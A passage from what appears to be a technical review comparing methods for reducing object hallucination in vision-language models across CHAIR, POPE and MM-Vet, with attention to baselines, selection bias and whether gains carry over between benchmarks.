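Caption precision rose by 16 points, while F1 on POPE rose by only 0.6. (With COCO's labels alone, caption precision reached 87.2%.) But the false "yes" rate on POPE fell by half, which F1 doesn't show. The result is clearer on the exhaustive version of POPE, where the precision of the model's "yes" answers rose from 58.7% to 64.5%. The model affirmed about the same share of present objects (86.1%, up from 85.7%), so a higher threshold for answering "yes" can't explain the gain. Caption coverage also rose a lot, so naming fewer objects can't explain the better captions.

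This is the best example here of a gain that carries over. It may carry over because the model can use the list it has just written both to describe the image and to answer yes/no questions. Without the list, the trained model's captions were still much better than the original model's, but its F1 on POPE fell below the original model's score. The training also uses COCO's own categories, so some of the improvement may come from practice with the test's vocabulary.

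The older LLaVA-1.3 showed the opposite pattern, gaining more on POPE than on captions. Its POPE F1 rose from 73.0% to 82.8%, and its caption precision from 79.9% to 86.2%. It had started with a strong bias toward answering "yes," which left more to correct on POPE. The same method can therefore seem to help mainly with captions or mainly with yes/no questions, depending on the model's initial weaknesses.

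### Steering methods that raise both headline scores

Activation steering adds a fixed set of numbers, called a vector, to a model's internal activations as it runs. In *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) added two vectors to selected attention heads. They computed a "truthfulness" vector from the difference between activations for right and wrong answers to questions. The "visual" vector came from the difference between activations for clear images with correct object lists and activations for noisy images with false lists. They then removed each vector in turn from LLaVA-1.5-7B.

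| Version | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 51.0% | 15.2% | 75.1% |
| Visual vector only | 42.4% | 13.2% | 81.4% |
| Truthfulness vector only | 34.2% | 11.7% | 81.7% |
| Both | 30.8% | 11.4% | 81.7% |

The visual vector alone achieved 43% of the full reduction in CHAIRs on captions and 95% of the full gain on POPE, possibly because a small shift in roughly the right direction is enough on POPE, whereas each vector separately improves captions.

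The baseline may also explain this result. The 75.1% score without steering matches what Yin, Si and Wang measured for LLaVA-1.5-7B with random sampling on POPE's adversarial GQA questions. Greedy decoding alone scored 80.9% on those questions, and Yin, Chen and colleagues ran their method at temperature 0, which amounts to greedy decoding. If the ablation used the same questions and a sampled baseline, the two vectors together added less than one point over greedy decoding, so removing one of them could hardly have changed the score much.

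REVIS, another steering method, has a stronger baseline because Wu, Shi and colleagues (*REVIS*, 2026) compare it with greedy decoding throughout. Their vector represents how seeing the image changes the model's activations, minus the part associated with guessing. They add it at a single layer, and only when the model's state drifts away from that direction. The next table shows both steering methods. The POPE scores are averages over its three COCO versions, and the last two columns are again based on published figures.

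| Method and model | CHAIRs | POPE accuracy | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vectors, LLaVA-1.5 | 51.0% → 30.8% | 81.4% → 86.8% | 72.8% → 86.6% | 10.0% → 13.0% |
| REVIS, LLaVA-1.5 | 54.0% → 30.0% | 85.6% → 86.7% | 78.3% → 83.3% | 7.2% → 10.0% |
| REVIS, LLaVA-NeXT | 30.0% → 26.0% | 88.5% → 89.1% | 81.2% → 84.1% | 4.2% → 5.8% |
| REVIS, Qwen2.5-VL | 31.0% → 25.0% | 88.2% → 90.0% | 79.8% → 86.4% | 3.4% → 6.4% |

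In every row, the methods improved CHAIRs, meaning that fewer captions mentioned invented objects, and raised POPE accuracy. They also increased the number of false "yes" answers to questions about absent objects, and REVIS nearly doubled that number on Qwen2.5-VL. REVIS didn't raise sensitivity on any of the three models, so its whole gain in POPE accuracy comes from a lower threshold for "yes".

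Unlike the steering methods, RLAIF-V has lower POPE accuracy and fewer false answers. Accuracy gains therefore suggest that steering carries over between formats and RLAIF-V's training doesn't, while counts of false claims about objects suggest the opposite.

The caption gains from REVIS also need checking. On LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions with a hallucination fell by 44%, but the share of named objects that were wrong fell only from 15.8% to 14.2%. On Qwen2.5-VL, the second share didn't fall at all. Captions that list fewer objects would produce this pattern, but so would errors concentrated in fewer captions, and Wu and colleagues don't report coverage alongside these scores.

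### Twelve gains in three formats

Two 2026 papers each compare six methods on one base model using CHAIR, POPE and a judge-scored test. *When Looking Is Not Enough*, by Cao, Zou and colleagues, uses LLaVA-1.5-7B and introduces LaSCD, which contrasts the model's final scores with those from an earlier layer. Wu and colleagues use Qwen2.5-VL-7B. None of the methods retrains the model. For example, the contrastive methods VCD, ICD and M3ID change how it picks tokens, VTI and REVIS steer its activations, and MemVR feeds image information back into its later layers.

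The judge-scored test in both papers is MM-Vet, which measures general ability. It is a poor substitute for a judge-scored hallucination test, but it shows whether a method also changes general ability. The table gives changes in points, and a negative change in CHAIRs is an improvement.

| Base model | Method | CHAIRs | Coverage | Caption length | POPE accuracy | POPE yes rate | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
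| LLaVA-1.5 | OPERA | −2.2 | −0.3 | −2.0 | +4.4 | – | +4.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VCD | −1.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +2.4 | – | −0.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | ICD | +6.2 | – | +2.8 | +3.1 | – | −1.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | DeCo | −7.2 | −0.4 | +2.8 | +3.1 | – | −1.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | MemVR | −2.4 | +2.5 | +0.9 | +5.7 | – | +4.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | LaSCD | −9.4 | +0.5 | −0.6 | +7.3 | – | +5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | VCD | +3.0 | – | – | +0.1 | +1.1 | −1.4 |
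| Qwen2.5-VL | M3ID | 0.0 | – | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | ONLY | +2.0 | – | – | 0.0 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | AGLA | −2.0 | – | – | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | VTI | +4.0 | – | – | −0.8 | +1.4 | −13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | REVIS | −6.0 | – | – | +1.8 | +4.8 | +2.0 |

The table omits ICD's coverage because the printed value, 16.3%, is the same as its CHAIRi and looks like a copying error. It omits yes rates for LLaVA-1.5 because some of the published scores are incompatible with each other. For example, DeCo has a published accuracy of 86.7% and an F1 of 89.2%, but the highest F1 possible at that accuracy is about 88.2%.

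All three scores improved for OPERA, MemVR, LaSCD and REVIS, and all three got worse for VTI, so they agreed in 5 of 12 cases. Caption and POPE scores improved or worsened together in five of the six LLaVA-1.5 rows. On Qwen2.5-VL, they did so in two of the five rows where both scores changed, if a change of a single POPE answer counts.

Wu and colleagues also ran their six methods on LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT with CHAIR and POPE. Across their three models, both scores changed in 13 comparisons and moved in the same direction in 6 of them. Three of those six were for REVIS. For the other five methods, which Wu and colleagues ran only as competitors, the scores moved in the same direction in 3 of 10 comparisons, no better than chance.

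The sizes of the gains follow the same pattern. These are rank correlations between the reduction in CHAIRs and the gain in POPE accuracy:

| Paper and base model | All six methods | Without the paper's own method |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Wu and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Wu and colleagues, LLaVA-NeXT | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.43 | 0.00 |

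With six methods, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant, and none of these does. Leaving out the paper's own method lowers all of them. A paper's new method tends to do well on every benchmark the paper reports, partly because researchers have less reason to publish a method that improves one score and harms another. Tables like these will therefore overstate how well gains carry over.

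Gains on the two hallucination benchmarks also don't correlate more strongly with each other than with gains on MM-Vet, although Campbell and Fiske's criteria would require them to. For Cao and colleagues' methods, the correlation with MM-Vet gains is 0.66 for captions and 0.83 for POPE. On Qwen2.5-VL, it is 0.83 for captions and 0.60 for POPE. Six methods are too few to rule out the required pattern, but it doesn't appear in the table.

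### Baselines, settings and small samples

Both papers test VCD on LLaVA-1.5, and its effect on POPE depends on the baseline. Cao and colleagues report a gain of 2.4 points over a baseline of 79.8%, while Wu and colleagues report a loss of 1.4 points from a baseline of 85.6%, obtained with greedy decoding. Different question sets may explain some of the gap between the baselines, but 79.8% is much closer to what sampling produces. All six methods gain on POPE against that low baseline, so the number of methods for which POPE and CHAIRs improve together is just the number that lowered CHAIRs.

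Copying results between papers adds to the problem. Cao and colleagues list the two-vector method of Yin, Chen and colleagues at 86.8% on POPE, a gain of 7.0 points over the baseline in Cao and colleagues' paper. In the original paper, the same score was a gain of 5.4 points.

A method's settings can also differ between benchmarks. LaSCD has an optional correction from an additional layer, which Cao and colleagues switch on for CHAIR but leave off by default. CHAIRs fell by 9.4 points with the correction on and by 3.0 with it off. LaSCD's single row in the table therefore seems to combine two versions of the method, each suited to its own test. Using the 3.0-point drop instead lowers the correlation for that paper from 0.77 to 0.60. LaSCD is still one of the more convincing caption methods, because coverage rose slightly in both versions.

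Wu and colleagues' CHAIRs values are all whole percentages, which suggests that they scored about 100 captions per model. A difference of two or three points would then come from two or three captions, and many of the differences in the lower half of the table could easily change sign on new images.

MMHal-Bench would make a better judge-scored column. *Seeing It or Not?* (2025) and *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (2026) belong in a fuller table because both use it alongside CHAIR, POPE and AMBER. *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) reports improvements on CHAIR, POPE and MMHal-Bench. *Decoding by Perturbation* (2026) reports that hallucination rate fell on MMHal-Bench and that LLaVA-1.5's adversarial POPE F1 rose from 76.2% to 80.3%, although greedy decoding alone reached 82.3% in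 Wu and colleagues' tests.

The largest judge-scored gain comes from training. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports that its preference data cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench by 50.8%, or roughly 30 of the 96 answers. It also reports low hallucination rates on two caption benchmarks. A change that large on MMHal-Bench is unlikely to be noise. But all three results come from papers introducing the method, so they have the same selection problem as LaSCD and REVIS.

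Gains carry over more reliably between benchmarks of the same format. *Beyond Seeing* (2026) compares four versions of preference optimization on Object HalBench and AMBER, which both score captions. All four improved on both benchmarks. CHAIRs on Object HalBench fell from 53.0% to between 36.0% and 40.3%, and CHAIR on AMBER fell from 7.7% to between 5.2% and 5.6%. Coverage on AMBER fell by one or two points. But the version with the best scores on Object HalBench wasn't the best on AMBER, so the ranking of methods by the size of their gains may differ on another set of images.
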